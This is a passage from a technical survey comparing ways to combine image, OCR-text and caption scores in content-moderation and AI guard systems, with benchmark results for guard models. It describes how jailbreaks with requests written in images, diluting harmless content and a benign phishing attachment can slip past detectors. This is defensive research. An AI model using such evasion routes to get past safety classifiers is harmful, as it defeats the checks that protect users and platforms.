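Correlated mistakes also make a set of detectors miss more than expected from their separate miss rates. Under a rule that blocks material when any detector flags it, harmful material gets through only if every detector misses it. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is the product of the separate rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 actions by AI agents that a safety system should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. With independent errors, they would together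 have missed 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%. Using a model from another company helped little. When one of the same models was paired with a layer of fixed text-matching rules that alone missed 13.4%, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

That is seven cases out of 560, and Yang found no correlation between the rules' failures and the models' failures but could not establish that they are independent. The study also contains no images. Still, it suggests that a second text classifier reading the same transcript of the bench would add less protection than a check that works differently. If OCR misread the threat, for example, both classifiers would receive the same wrong words.

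### A phishing filter that combines several channels

Emails raise the same problem because one dangerous link can appear among harmless text and ordinary sender details. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud, 2026) describes a filter that gives links, message headers, text and attachments separate scores from 0 to 100. If an email has several links, the filter uses the highest link score. The paper came from a graduation project, but it gives an unusually detailed comparison of rules for combining the scores.

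One of the filter's two fallback rules is a weighted average with weights of 0.35 for links, 0.30 for headers, 0.25 for text and 0.10 for attachments, leaving out any channel that the email lacks. Suppose the link scores 100, the headers and text score 0, and there is no attachment. The result is

$$\frac{0.35 \times 100}{0.35 + 0.30 + 0.25} \approx 39$$

The filter rates the link as certainly harmful but the email as a whole as fairly safe. Under the same formula, attaching a harmless file lowers the email's score to 35, so a sender could use one to make a phishing email look safer.

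The other fallback is a noisy-OR in which each channel $c$ has a reliability $r_c$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{risk} = 100\left(1 - \prod_c \left(1 - r_c\,\frac{s_c}{100}\right)\right)$$

All reliabilities are 1 by default, which gives the email with the dangerous link a score of 100. The filter's normal rule is a calibrated noisy-OR, which converts each channel's score into a probability of phishing and then combines the probabilities.

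Ismail and colleagues tested this rule on 10,677 emails, of which roughly 85% were legitimate, 5% spam and 10% phishing. The score of each email came from a version of the combiner that had not seen that type of email during fitting. They counted ordinary spam as a false alarm if the filter called it phishing. The text model supplied two possible channels, a "content risk" and a probability of phishing. (F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

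| Channels in the calibrated noisy-OR | Phishing caught | False alarms | F1 | Spam called phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links, headers, content risk | 89.8% | 4.4% | 0.774 | 58% |
| Links, headers, content risk, phishing probability | 84.4% | 0.1% | 0.912 | 0.4% |
| Links, headers, phishing probability | 88.1% | 0.5% | 0.914 | 0.4% |

Content risk did badly because it was 1 minus the probability that an email is legitimate, so it was high for ordinary spam as well as phishing. The first combination labeled 93.9% of a set of real spam held out from fitting as phishing, compared with 3.6% for the combination without content risk. Image moderators could make the same mistake by using a general offensive-language score in a rule meant for threats. A noisy-OR is especially sensitive to this mistake because no other channel can lower the combined score.

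Adding the phishing probability to the first combination reduced the share of phishing it caught. This seems odd, because adding a channel to a plain noisy-OR can't lower its score. Presumably the calibration changed with the set of channels.

The 0.914 is weak evidence of real performance. Only the text channel used the project's real model, while the link and header channels used simpler stand-ins. The text model may also have seen some of the real phishing emails in training. When Ismail and colleagues lowered its probabilities on those emails to the level it reached on synthetic ones, the share caught fell from 100% to 87.5%. The threshold, which they set on synthetic emails, gave about 21% false alarms in a test on real ones. But the dilution from 100 to 39 is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the quality of the benchmark.

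### Learned combiners and fixed rules

Instead of choosing a formula, a developer can train a small classifier on the scores. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) writes this as

$$\hat{y} = h\big([\,p^{\text{img}};\,p^{\text{text}}\,]\big)$$

where $p^{\text{img}}$ and $p^{\text{text}}$ are the probabilities from the image and text classifiers, and $h$ is the final classifier. Such a combiner can learn that one detector is unreliable or that a caption often repeats the pictured words. It assumes that future posts will resemble those it learned from.

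Ismail and colleagues tried a learned combiner and rejected it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 99% of phishing emails, compared with 63% for the weighted average. But the advantage collapsed when they tested learned combiners on kinds of email missing from the training data, because the combiners had learned to recognise the programs that generated the synthetic emails. A platform that trained a combiner on a few hundred posts like the bench post could get similarly inflated results, especially if most of the posts came from the same campaign. Training also can't separate the school poster from the bench post if their scores are the same.

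Fixed policy rules replace the formula with conditions that a person writes. For instance, a moderation team could bar the system from automatically publishing any post whose extracted text scores above 0.80, whatever the picture scores. These rules are easy to explain and audit and need no training data, but each depends on its author having foreseen the cases that matter.

The phishing filter's link checker uses a more elaborate rule to combine a score $u$ for the web address with a score $h$ for the site's host. The combined score is normally $0.60u + 0.40h$. When $h$ is above 0.60 and $u$ is at least 0.05, the weights change to 0.25 and 0.75, because the host score is more reliable there. Other conditions cover link shorteners and hosts that look very clean. The developers based these rules on what they learned about each model's mistakes, but the rules also create abrupt jumps in the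 combined score. With $h = 0.70$, raising the address score from 0.04 to 0.05 raises the combined score from 0.30 to 0.54, which changes the link's classification from harmless to phishing.

Rules also accumulate and go out of date. Ismail and colleagues deleted one condition after linking it to about 80 extra misses per benchmark run. The fixed rules in Yang's study, which detect harm instead of combining scores, missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections used in developing them. They missed 52.9% in a third collection, which was mostly about cloud services and software infrastructure.

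### Fixed weights and a capped sum

A system for police and legal investigations shows what a weighted average can still do when words carry most of the meaning. Shill (2026), in *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics*, scores a picture, its extracted text and any associated text, such as a chat message or a report, against ten labels, including "threat of violence" and "neutral". The weights are 1.0 for the picture, 1.0 for the extracted text and 1.2 for the associated text, which Shill considers more reliable than OCR output. The system leaves a missing part out of both sums in the average, so the absence of a caption doesn't lower the score. (This is right when the part doesn't exist but risky when its check failed.)

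With these weights, the threat score of the bench post is 0.31, or 0.46 without the caption. The system picks the label with the highest average and applies no threshold, so the threat score has to be higher than the "neutral" score. Suppose the picture and the caption each score 0.90 for "neutral" and the words in the picture score 0.05. The average for "neutral" is then 0.63 with the caption and 0.48 without it, which is higher than the threat score in both cases.

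The reported results are much better than this example suggests. Shill found that the system was right about 33 of 35 images with embedded text and no associated text. Adding the extracted text changed the verdict for 12 of the 35. Since only two final verdicts were wrong, at least 10 of those changes were corrections, and the system would have been right about only 21 to 25 of the images from the picture alone. This is good evidence that reading the words helps, but weak evidence for the weights, because Shill compared no other weights and gives no false-alarm rate. The 35 images appear to have been harmful, in which case a system that flagged everything would have been right about all of them.

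An older spam filter tried to prevent dilution with a different formula. Zhang, Damiani and colleagues (2022), in *A Late Multi-Modal Fusion Model for Detecting Hybrid Spam E-mail*, rejected linear fusion because an email with a spam image is still spam when its text is harmless. Their function simplifies to

$$P = \min\big(1,\ \tanh(P_{\text{text}}) + \tanh(P_{\text{image}})\big)$$

and the filter calls an email spam if $P$ is above 0.5. One score can reach this alone at about 0.55. Two scores of 0.26 are also enough, even though each on its own suggests that the email is probably fine.

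On 300 emails that they assembled from separate text and image collections, the filter was right 92.3% of the time and caught 97.4% of the spam. It also flagged roughly 20 of the 150 legitimate emails. To save time, they left out OCR, which took about 2.2 seconds per image on their computer, and used an image classifier trained to recognise spam pictures. That could work for advertisements with a recognisable style. For the bench, the only scores to combine would be 0.02 for the picture and 0.05 for the caption, and no formula could detect the threat from them because neither classifier had processed its words.

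### False alarms add up

The maximum and the noisy-OR protect against dilution by letting any one detector trigger a block, which gives every detector a chance to be wrong. If three detectors each raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless posts that the system blocks is

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

On a million harmless posts, that is about 59,000 wrongful blocks instead of 20,000. To bring the total false positive rate back to 2%, each detector's rate would have to fall to about 0.67%, which requires higher thresholds that miss more threats.

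The actual combined false-alarm rate depends on how much the detectors' errors overlap. If all three made the same mistakes, it would stay at 2%, and it can never exceed the sum of 6%. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), two guard models each set to a 1% false-alarm rate reached 1.8% together, so their mistakes hardly overlapped. *ReAP* (2026), which uses two detectors to monitor robots for failures, notes that a false-alarm guarantee for each detector doesn't carry over to the pair. If each is guaranteed to stay within 2%, the pair is only guaranteed to stay within 4%.

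Independence can also be a poor assumption. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) studied teams of vision-language models that each watched one camera and reported whether they could see an object. When the object was absent, forecasts of the teams' accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by 11.0 percentage points on average. A model that allowed for correlated errors was off by 2.6 points, even though it had been fitted on only four cameras. A platform can therefore estimate its combined false-alarm rate much better by running its detectors together on a sample of harmless posts and counting how many posts at least one detector flags.

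Scoring a picture in OpenAI's six image categories, and its extracted text and caption in 13 text categories each, produces 32 scores. If each score had a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 6.2%.

Adding irrelevant detectors can also make the combined score less accurate. Li, Yu and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.1% with two detectors on products that had only surface defects. When they used all five, including one that counted parts, the AUROC fell to 78.4%. Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss the bench, since only one of its three scores is high. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* describes the same trade-off for objects that only one camera can see.

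*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can make guard models raise false alarms on harmless images.

### When the provider changes the model

A threshold chosen for one version of a detector may not suit the next. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. In 2024, it said that scores would be much more consistent across future models, but there has been little chance to check this because in June 2026 it still described the September 2024 version as its moderation model. An application that requests `omni-moderation-latest` would receive a new version without a change to its code. If that version scored the threat on the bench 0.75 instead of 0.90, a rule that blocks scores above 0.80 would no longer block it.

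Error rates can change a lot between model versions. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and raised four false alarms. The version may not fully explain the difference, because an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6, with different instructions, had 38 misses and six false alarms. A provider may also switch versions without an obvious sign. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered.

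A platform can prepare for a change in a detector's model by storing the model's name with every score and keeping a fixed set of labelled posts, including threats on benches and anti-bullying posters. When the name changes, the platform can rescore the set, refit that detector's calibration and then check the threshold for the combined score. The threshold needs its own check because the detector's new scale affects every combined score that uses it.

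## Judging the picture and the words together

Even well-calibrated scores and a sensible formula can't give the right answer when the scores leave out the detail that matters, as two posters show. One is an anti-bullying poster with a threat printed in a speech bubble above the line "If someone says this to you, tell a teacher". The other originally had only the line about the teacher, but a pupil wrote the same threat above it in marker pen and posted a photo to frighten a classmate.

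An OCR engine that reads both posters correctly returns identical text, so a text classifier gives both the same score, say 0.90. An image classifier that looks for violence and nudity gives both photos 0.02 because each shows only a poster on a wall. The platform should publish the first photo and block the second, but any rule that receives only these two scores must treat the photos alike, whether it uses the average, the maximum, the noisy-OR or a classifier trained on the scores.

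The best such a rule can do is follow the majority. If a share $q$ of the posts with these scores are real threats, its error rate on them can't fall below

$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

With $q = 0.8$, the best rule blocks all of these posts, and one in five is harmless. More training data gives a better estimate of $q$ but doesn't lower the limit.

A third score can help. For example, a handwriting detector would separate these two posters, though it would misjudge an anti-bullying poster that pupils had lettered by hand. Passing on more than scores also helps, and KidsNanny gives a language model the whole transcript and a list of objects. However, the transcripts and object lists for these two photos could be identical, because the photos differ in how the words appear on the poster. The same problem arises when scores are low, as with the rooftop photo and the wish to fly.

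Researchers have tested models on this kind of joint meaning since at least 2020, when Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset appeared. To classify a meme, a model has to relate the printed words to the picture behind them, and it often has to know which group the joke is about. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) gave several models only the image, so the models had to read the words themselves. GPT-5.1 had the highest F1, at 0.878, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 0.872. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.821, even though Google puts harm from the combination of words and picture outside the model's scope. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.674, only slightly above the 0.667 that a model would get by flagging every meme if half of them were hateful.

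GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both have newer successors, which may do better. Bai and colleagues call Hateful Memes the hardest of their six image tests for every model, but their results contradict this. GPT-5.1, for example, scored only 0.543 on UnsafeBench.

### What a joint guard receives and returns

SingGuard itself is a family of joint guard models from Ant Group, with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It receives the user's text $q$, any images $I$, the chatbot's answer $a$ if there is one, and a policy $P$ made up of rules in plain language:

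$$f(q, I, a, P) = (y, z, c)$$

Here $y$ is the verdict, $c$ is the title of the broken rule, and $z$ is optional written reasoning. In $z$, the model describes the content, marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and then gives its verdict.

Since the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model. For the two posters, the operator could write a rule against threats of violence, with an exception for text that quotes a threat in order to prevent or report it. The model receives the image, so it can in principle use the speech bubble and the marker pen to apply the exception. The verdict covers only the rules in the policy, so if the operator forgets to include threats, the correct output for the threat on the park bench is "safe".

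Guard models have trouble following a changed policy. Bai and colleagues tested this on 2,000 examples whose correct verdict depended on the rules supplied. When a new rule made previously acceptable content unsafe, SingGuard's reasoning mode applied the rule in 57.0% of cases, compared with 38.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model. When the rule that the content would normally break was not in force, SingGuard correctly answered "safe" in 72.2% of cases, slightly less often than Qwen3-VL-8B at 73.8%. Dropping a rule isn't quite the same as adding an exception to one, but an operator who writes a careful exception for prevention campaigns still can't count on the guard to apply it.

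SingGuard does better under a fixed policy. Across eight public benchmarks of images with text, the 8B model had an average F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.835 for GPT-5.1. On the image part of the developers' own benchmark, which consists mostly of harmless pictures of sensitive subjects, it caught 96.1% of the unsafe images, but about three in ten of the images it flagged were harmless. Performance didn't rise steadily with model size. On attacks that combine image and text, the 2B and 8B models caught about 92%, while the 4B model caught 67%.

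### What written reasoning adds

SingGuard can answer at once (fast mode), reason first (slow mode), or decide case by case (hybrid mode). In hybrid mode, it first produces a provisional verdict $y_0$ and calculates a confidence from the probabilities of the two possible labels:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p(y_0)}{p(\text{safe}) + p(\text{unsafe})}$$

If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the model stops there. Otherwise it goes on to write its reasoning and a final verdict.

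| Mode | Time per item | F1, images | F1, images with text | Accuracy, changed policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.43 s | 0.906 | 0.902 | 71.95% |
| Hybrid | 0.67 s | 0.910 | 0.909 | 73.83% |
| Slow | 7.28 s | 0.912 | 0.910 | 74.15% |

Slow mode takes 17 times as long as fast mode and gains less than one point of F1 on images, with or without text. It gains a little more when the policy changes. Fast mode scored higher on plain-text chatbot answers. Hybrid mode keeps most of the gain and adds little time, averaging 0.67 seconds. If reasoning about a case takes as long as it does in slow mode, the model reasoned about at most 9% of cases in hybrid mode.

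Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, goes further and leaves out the reasoning altogether. Na's model, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters. It condenses the request, the answer and the image into one internal representation $h$ and converts that directly into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(g(h))$$

where $g$ is a small classifier and $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. The comparison was with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons in writing. At judging a chatbot's answers, ResponseGuard had an average F1 of 77.3 against 76.6, and it needed 68 milliseconds per verdict instead of 10.1 seconds. At judging users' requests, it was behind by 75.9 to 78.7.

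Almost all of that deficit came from tests with images. Na found that ResponseGuard's precision fell from 81.7% on text to 67.7% on images, so it raises too many false alarms about pictures. Na suspects that the vision component is the cause, because neither guard's training had adapted it, but did not retrain it to check. The guard also raises false alarms when it checks an answer sentence by sentence as the chatbot writes it. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

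Na then had GuardReasoner-VL write its reasoning several times for the same input. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. When the model gave its verdict, about 6% of its attention was on the image, compared with the 47% expected if attention were spread evenly. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but together the two results suggest that the written reasoning often has little effect on the verdict.

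Reasoning may still help during training. Zhu and colleagues trained two versions of OMNIGUARD-7B from the same base model, one on safety labels alone and one on labels with written critiques from larger models. Adding the critiques raised average F1 by 1.2 to 2.1 points on text, images, video and audio. For video with text and audio with text, training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the base model, while training with critiques improved it. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than Na's, whose two guards also differ in their base models and training objectives.

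Guards that do reason can often do so more briefly. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, a different group, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), trained a successor to GuardReasoner-VL that also handles video and audio. During training they penalised long reasoning, but only when the verdict was right. This cut the 7B model's average output from 280 to 177 tokens. Its F1 on users' requests was 86.4 with the penalty and 86.1 without it.

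GuardReasoner-Omni's results cover 32 test sets, 24 of them on requests. The 7B model's average F1 on requests was 82.0 for text, 92.4 for images, 81.2 for video and 86.0 for audio. The image figure combines images alone with images that come with text. Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, separated the two for the 3B model, which scored 96.8 on images with text but only 76.9 on images alone. One of the test sets that pairs images with text is HoliSafe, where Barrios and Barrios showed that a model can do well using only the typed request. The typed text may therefore account for much of the 96.8. A photo of a bench that contains a written threat and has no caption is closer to the images-alone case, where the model scored lower.

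### Safety, usefulness and reliability

Developers usually test their own guards on benchmarks they chose. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, with about 184,000 samples from 37 sources and 15 models. The safety score measures how well a model catches harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the usefulness score measures how often it lets ordinary harmless requests through. The reliability score depends on false alarms in two further tests. One pairs a harmless picture with harmless text that is phrased like a known attack, such as a request for steps to carry out the activity in the image. The other replaces harmful content with a blank image, silence or filler words.

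Wang and colleagues combine the three scores with a geometric mean, so a very low score in one area pulls the result down sharply:

$$S = (S_{\text{safety}} \times S_{\text{useful}} \times S_{\text{reliable}})^{1/3}$$

MiMo-V2.5, a general-purpose model, came first with 91.9, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 87.6 and OMNIGUARD-7B with 86.0. The scores in the last three columns of the table, each from a single test set, are more informative.

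| Model | Safety | Usefulness | Reliability | Caught: harm from two harmless parts | Caught: harmful request written in the image | Flagged: harmless pair phrased like an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 58% | 90% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 71% | 99% | 37% |
| OMNIGUARD-7B | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 8% | 77% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 73% | 95% | 74% |
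| Average of all models tested | – | – | – | 39% | 78% | 46% |

The first of the three single tests uses material from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, in which neither the picture nor the text is harmful alone. These cases most need a joint judgement, and the models caught 39% of them on average. OMNIGUARD's developers use the rooftop photo and the wish to fly to explain why guards need to consider image and text together, yet the 7B model caught only 8%.

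GuardReasoner-Omni caught a much higher share, 73%, but it also flagged 74% of the harmless pairs phrased like attacks. The two figures come from different test sets, so they don't prove that it was guessing. But such similar rates may mean that it responds more to suspicious wording than to what the picture and the words mean together.

The results for writing in images are better. In the test shown in the table, the attacker puts a forbidden request in the picture and sends it with harmless text, much like the threat on the bench with a caption about the weather. The average model caught 78%. In a harder version, the attacker also encrypts or otherwise disguises the words, and the average fell to 43%.

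Further training on safety data made some models more prone to false alarms. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, which raised its safety score by 6.1 points on ordinary requests and 21.2 points on jailbreaks but lowered its reliability by 12.4 points. Some guards flagged inputs whose content had been blanked out. MultiGuard, a small classifier that works from another model's internal representations, flagged 77% of these inputs on average, while OMNIGUARD and GuardReasoner-Omni flagged almost none.

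The comparison leaves out SingGuard, ResponseGuard and the strongest general models of late 2026. The 39% figure is therefore a better guide to how specialised guards perform than to what the best current models can do.

### Teaching a guard how the parts relate

Harmless material can dilute the risk signal in a joint guard, as it does in a weighted average. Jiang and colleagues kept the same harmful component in a request and added more and more harmless material. The share of these requests caught fell from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 73% to 56% for GuardReasoner-Omni-3B.

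They therefore trained their own guard, PerceptGuard, with explicit constraints on how its risk scores should relate. During training, the model scores each part of the request alone, giving $r_i$, and then the whole request, giving the joint risk $r_J$. It is penalized whenever the scores break the applicable constraint.

The first constraint is for composed harm, where every part is harmless alone but the whole isn't. The joint risk must exceed the highest separate risk by at least 0.2:

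$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 + \max_i r_i - r_J\big)$$

Suppose the rooftop photo scores 0.05, the wish to fly scores 0.04, and the pair scores 0.10. The pair should score at least 0.25, so the penalty is 0.15. A score of 0.25 would still be below a blocking threshold of 0.5, but the model also trains on ordinary safe and unsafe labels, which push the score higher.

For diluted harm, exactly one part is harmful and the whole is harmful too. If $r_h$ is the risk of the harmful part, harmless company may lower the joint risk by no more than 0.05:

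$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\ r_h - r_J - 0.05\big)$$

If the bench photo containing the threat scores 0.90 alone, the photo and its weather caption must score at least 0.85 together.

The last constraint covers requests in which every part and the whole are harmless. It stops the model from satisfying the first constraint by treating all combinations as suspicious:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\big(0,\ r_J - \max_i r_i - 0.05\big)$$

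If a picture of a plain bench scores 0.02 and a question about its wood scores 0.03, their joint score may therefore be at most 0.08. In all three formulas, the training procedure treats the separate scores as fixed, so the model can't avoid a penalty by changing them instead of the joint score.

None of the three constraints covers the anti-bullying poster, whose words are harmful alone but harmless in context. The second doesn't apply because the whole is harmless, and the third doesn't apply because the words are harmful. Only the ordinary labels teach PerceptGuard to lower its score in such cases. The constraints don't seem to have caused much harm there, although the second could have made the model too suspicious. Jiang and colleagues tested the model on material whose parts may look unsafe although their joint meaning is harmless, and its false-alarm rate was 13.55 percentage points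 below that of the best competing model.

The main test was a set of 11,024 harmful requests to systems that generate video with sound. PerceptGuard caught 86.1% of them, compared with 71.5% for GuardReasoner-Omni-3B and 61.4% for Qwen3-Omni-30B. On 550 harmless requests, PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.6%, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni-3B and 10.2% for Qwen3-Omni-30B.

The constraints account for only part of the gain:

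| Training | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Safety labels only | 71.4% |
| With the three constraints | 76.2% |
| With written reasoning as well | 82.2% |
| With labels for the type of attack as well | 86.1% |

PerceptGuard didn't write any reasoning when it made these decisions, so the rise from 76.2% to 82.2% is further evidence that reasoning can help in training even if the guard never produces it in use.

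PerceptGuard's developers built the benchmark themselves and trained the model on data annotated for the same kinds of harm and attack, which gives it an advantage over the other two models. Even so, GuardReasoner-Omni caught more than PerceptGuard when a request had just two parts and only one was openly harmful, the arrangement closest to the bench photo and its caption. PerceptGuard also treats an image and any words in it as a single part. A developer could apply the same constraints to the picture, the extracted text and the caption to protect against dilution within the image, but Jiang and colleagues did not try this.

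### Checking how image and text interact

PerceptGuard compares separate and joint risks only in training. FlowGuard, from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, makes a similar comparison every time someone sends a request. It runs the chatbot's own model once with the text alone, once with the image and a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image", and once with both. Each run gives a probability distribution for the first token of the answer, which $P_t$, $P_v$ and $P_{mm}$ stand for below. FlowGuard then calculates four numbers:

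$$U_v = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_t), \qquad U_t = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{mm} \parallel P_v)$$

$$R = 1 - \text{JSD}(P_t \parallel P_v), \qquad S = \frac{H(P_t) + H(P_v)}{2} - H(P_{mm})$$

The first two measure how far the joint prediction departs from the text-only and image-only predictions. $R$ measures how well those two predictions agree. $S$ uses $H$, the uncertainty of a distribution, to measure whether having both inputs makes the model more certain. With ordinary photos and questions, it usually does. In one type of attack, $S$ fell to −0.31, compared with 0.42 for harmless inputs. The negative value means the model was less certain with both inputs than, on average, with one at a time.

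Yeon and colleagues calculated these numbers for 10,000 ordinary pairs of photos and questions and used them to train a detector to flag unusual combinations, without any examples of attacks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old and poorly protected model, an attack with forbidden instructions written in the image succeeded 84.0% of the time without protection and 7.2% with FlowGuard. The success rate of attacks that combined image and text fell from between 84% and 96% to about 9%. FlowGuard was weaker against attacks that used only text, some of which still succeeded 13 to 14% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per request.

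FlowGuard measures whether an input is unusual, not whether it breaks a rule. It doesn't take a policy as input or identify a category of harm, so a moderator can't use it to explain why one poster is acceptable and the other isn't. It could also flag a harmless screenshot because text-heavy screenshots differ from the photos in its training set. It seems better suited to protecting a chatbot from attacks than to deciding what a platform should publish. The operator needs access to the model's token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

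### Joint judgement against separate scores

Joint judgement is clearly more accurate in principle, because a joint guard receives the information needed to tell the two posters apart. In practice, the guards in Wang and colleagues' comparison missed most of the harm that arises only from the combination of picture and words, and several raised false alarms at rates no platform could accept. Where the harm lies in one part alone, as in the bench example, a good text classifier with a correct transcript may do just as well.

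A joint guard doesn't have to be slow. ResponseGuard takes about 0.16 seconds when the input includes an image, not much more than the 0.12 seconds KidsNanny takes for its separate steps, though these times come from different machines and tasks. A joint guard that writes out its reasoning can take 7 to 10 seconds, which is too slow for a busy platform to use on every post.

Separate scores are easier to audit than a joint verdict. A moderator who sees 0.02 for the picture and 0.90 for the words knows to check the transcript. A joint guard may return a rule's title and a paragraph of explanation, which could be more useful than any score for the posters because it can mention the speech bubble. But the explanation isn't a reliable record of how the guard reached its verdict. In Na's test, GuardReasoner-VL usually gave the same verdict after writing different reasoning, so a moderator should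 check the explanation against the image.

Joint guards may also miss small lettering. Baidu's tests showed that a vision-language model is much worse than a dedicated engine at locating text, and a guard that doesn't read the threat in a picture of a bench will judge only the bench. The guards score high on requests written in images, but those attacks typically fill the picture with large, clear type, so the scores may not hold for small lettering. The studies' main results don't separate large lettering from small, so it is unknown how often guards miss small lettering.

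### A hybrid that keeps both

A system can use both separate and joint scoring. It can run OCR on every image and score the picture, the transcript and the caption separately, then give a fast joint guard the image, the caption and the transcript with the position of each line. The transcript helps the guard read small lettering it might otherwise miss, and the image shows whether the words are in a speech bubble or written in marker pen.

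The system can then compare the joint score with the separate ones. For the park bench, the transcript might score 0.90 and the joint guard 0.88, so no further check is needed. For the anti-bullying poster, the scores might be 0.90 and 0.10. A large drop like this can mean that the joint guard detected a harmless context, but it can also mean that the guard missed the threat, so a guard that reasons or a person should review the case more slowly. A joint score far above all the separate ones should get the same review, because it may indicate composed harm.

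SingGuard's hybrid mode uses a simpler trigger, the guard's own confidence. This works only if the guard is less confident when it is wrong. A guard that misses the threat may classify a photo of a bench as safe with high confidence. For some guards, confidence also carries almost no information. Na found that 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were practically 0 or 1. Comparing the joint score with a separate text score avoids this weakness because the text score doesn't depend on what the joint guard detects.

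Several results support parts of this design. In its hybrid mode, SingGuard reasons about only a small share of cases and is nearly as accurate as when it reasons about all of them. When Na set aside the half of cases about which ResponseGuard was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, and for images from 20.1% to 8.4%. Half is far too many cases for human reviewers. Na proposed sending uncertain cases to a slower guard but did not test how well that guard would handle them. Yang found that combining different kinds of checks misses less than combining similar ones, which supports keeping the separate text classifier, although that study had no images.

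None of these studies tests the whole arrangement, and none tests using a large gap between the joint score and the text score as a trigger. A platform could test both with matched pairs like the two posters, which have the same words but require different decisions. Ordinary test sets contain few such pairs, so a system can score well on those sets without having to tell a quoted threat from a real one.

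## What to do when the signals disagree

For the park bench post, the image classifier returns 0.02 and the text classifier returns 0.90. Both scores are correct, because the scenery is harmless and the words are a threat, so neither score is a reason to doubt the other. A system that uses a score between the two may publish the threat.

### What counts as a conflict

Two signals conflict only if they can't both be right. A simple test is to write each one as a full sentence that names what the detector examined.

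| Signals | Can both be right? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The scenery is harmless; the words are a threat | Yes | Treat the words as a threat, whatever the scenery scores |
| The words are a threat when read alone; the whole poster is harmless | Yes | Check that something in the image supports the harmless reading |
| One reader transcribes "kill"; another transcribes "bill" | No | Read the words again from a closer crop |
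| One joint guard rates the whole image harmful; another rates it safe | No | Withhold an automatic decision and get another check |
| The caption describes a printed campaign poster; the picture shows handwriting | No | Investigate only if the policy has an exception for campaigns |

The second row shows the anti-bullying poster. The text classifier received only the quoted threat and the joint guard received the whole poster, so their scores can differ widely and both be correct.

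In the third row, the two readers read the same letters differently, and at most one is right. Suppose the sentence scores 0.90 with "kill" and 0.05 with "bill". The average, 0.475, is wrong for either word, so the system has to find out which word is on the bench.

Research on vision-language models is mostly about factual mismatches like the one in the last row. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, distinguish three kinds. The text may mention an object that isn't in the picture, give an object the wrong attribute (a red apple when the picture shows a green one), or get a relationship wrong (a cat on the table when it is on the floor). If a user asks what colour the ball is and the picture has no ball, a chatbot should say so, but a moderator can ignore most such mismatches, since calling a cat a dog breaks no rule. A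 post can also contain a threat without any mismatch, as when the bench photo has the accurate caption "A park bench".

### Two rules for opposite verdicts

When two joint guards have both examined the whole image and reached opposite verdicts, Dempster-Shafer theory, from the 1960s and 1970s, offers a way to combine them. It lets each source assign part of its belief to "unknown", which distinguishes a source with no evidence from one whose evidence is evenly balanced.

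The first guard gives 0.9 to safe and 0.1 to unknown. The second gives 0.9 to harmful and 0.1 to unknown. Multiplying each of the first guard's values by each of the second's gives four products:

- safe and harmful: $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which is a contradiction
- safe and unknown: $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, which supports safe
- unknown and harmful: $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, which supports harmful
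- unknown and unknown: $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which stays unknown

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.81 and divides the rest by what remains, 0.19. With $s$, $h$ and $u$ for safe, harmful and unknown, the general formulas are

$$C = s_1h_2 + h_1s_2, \qquad h = \frac{h_1h_2 + h_1u_2 + u_1h_2}{1-C}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{1-C}$$

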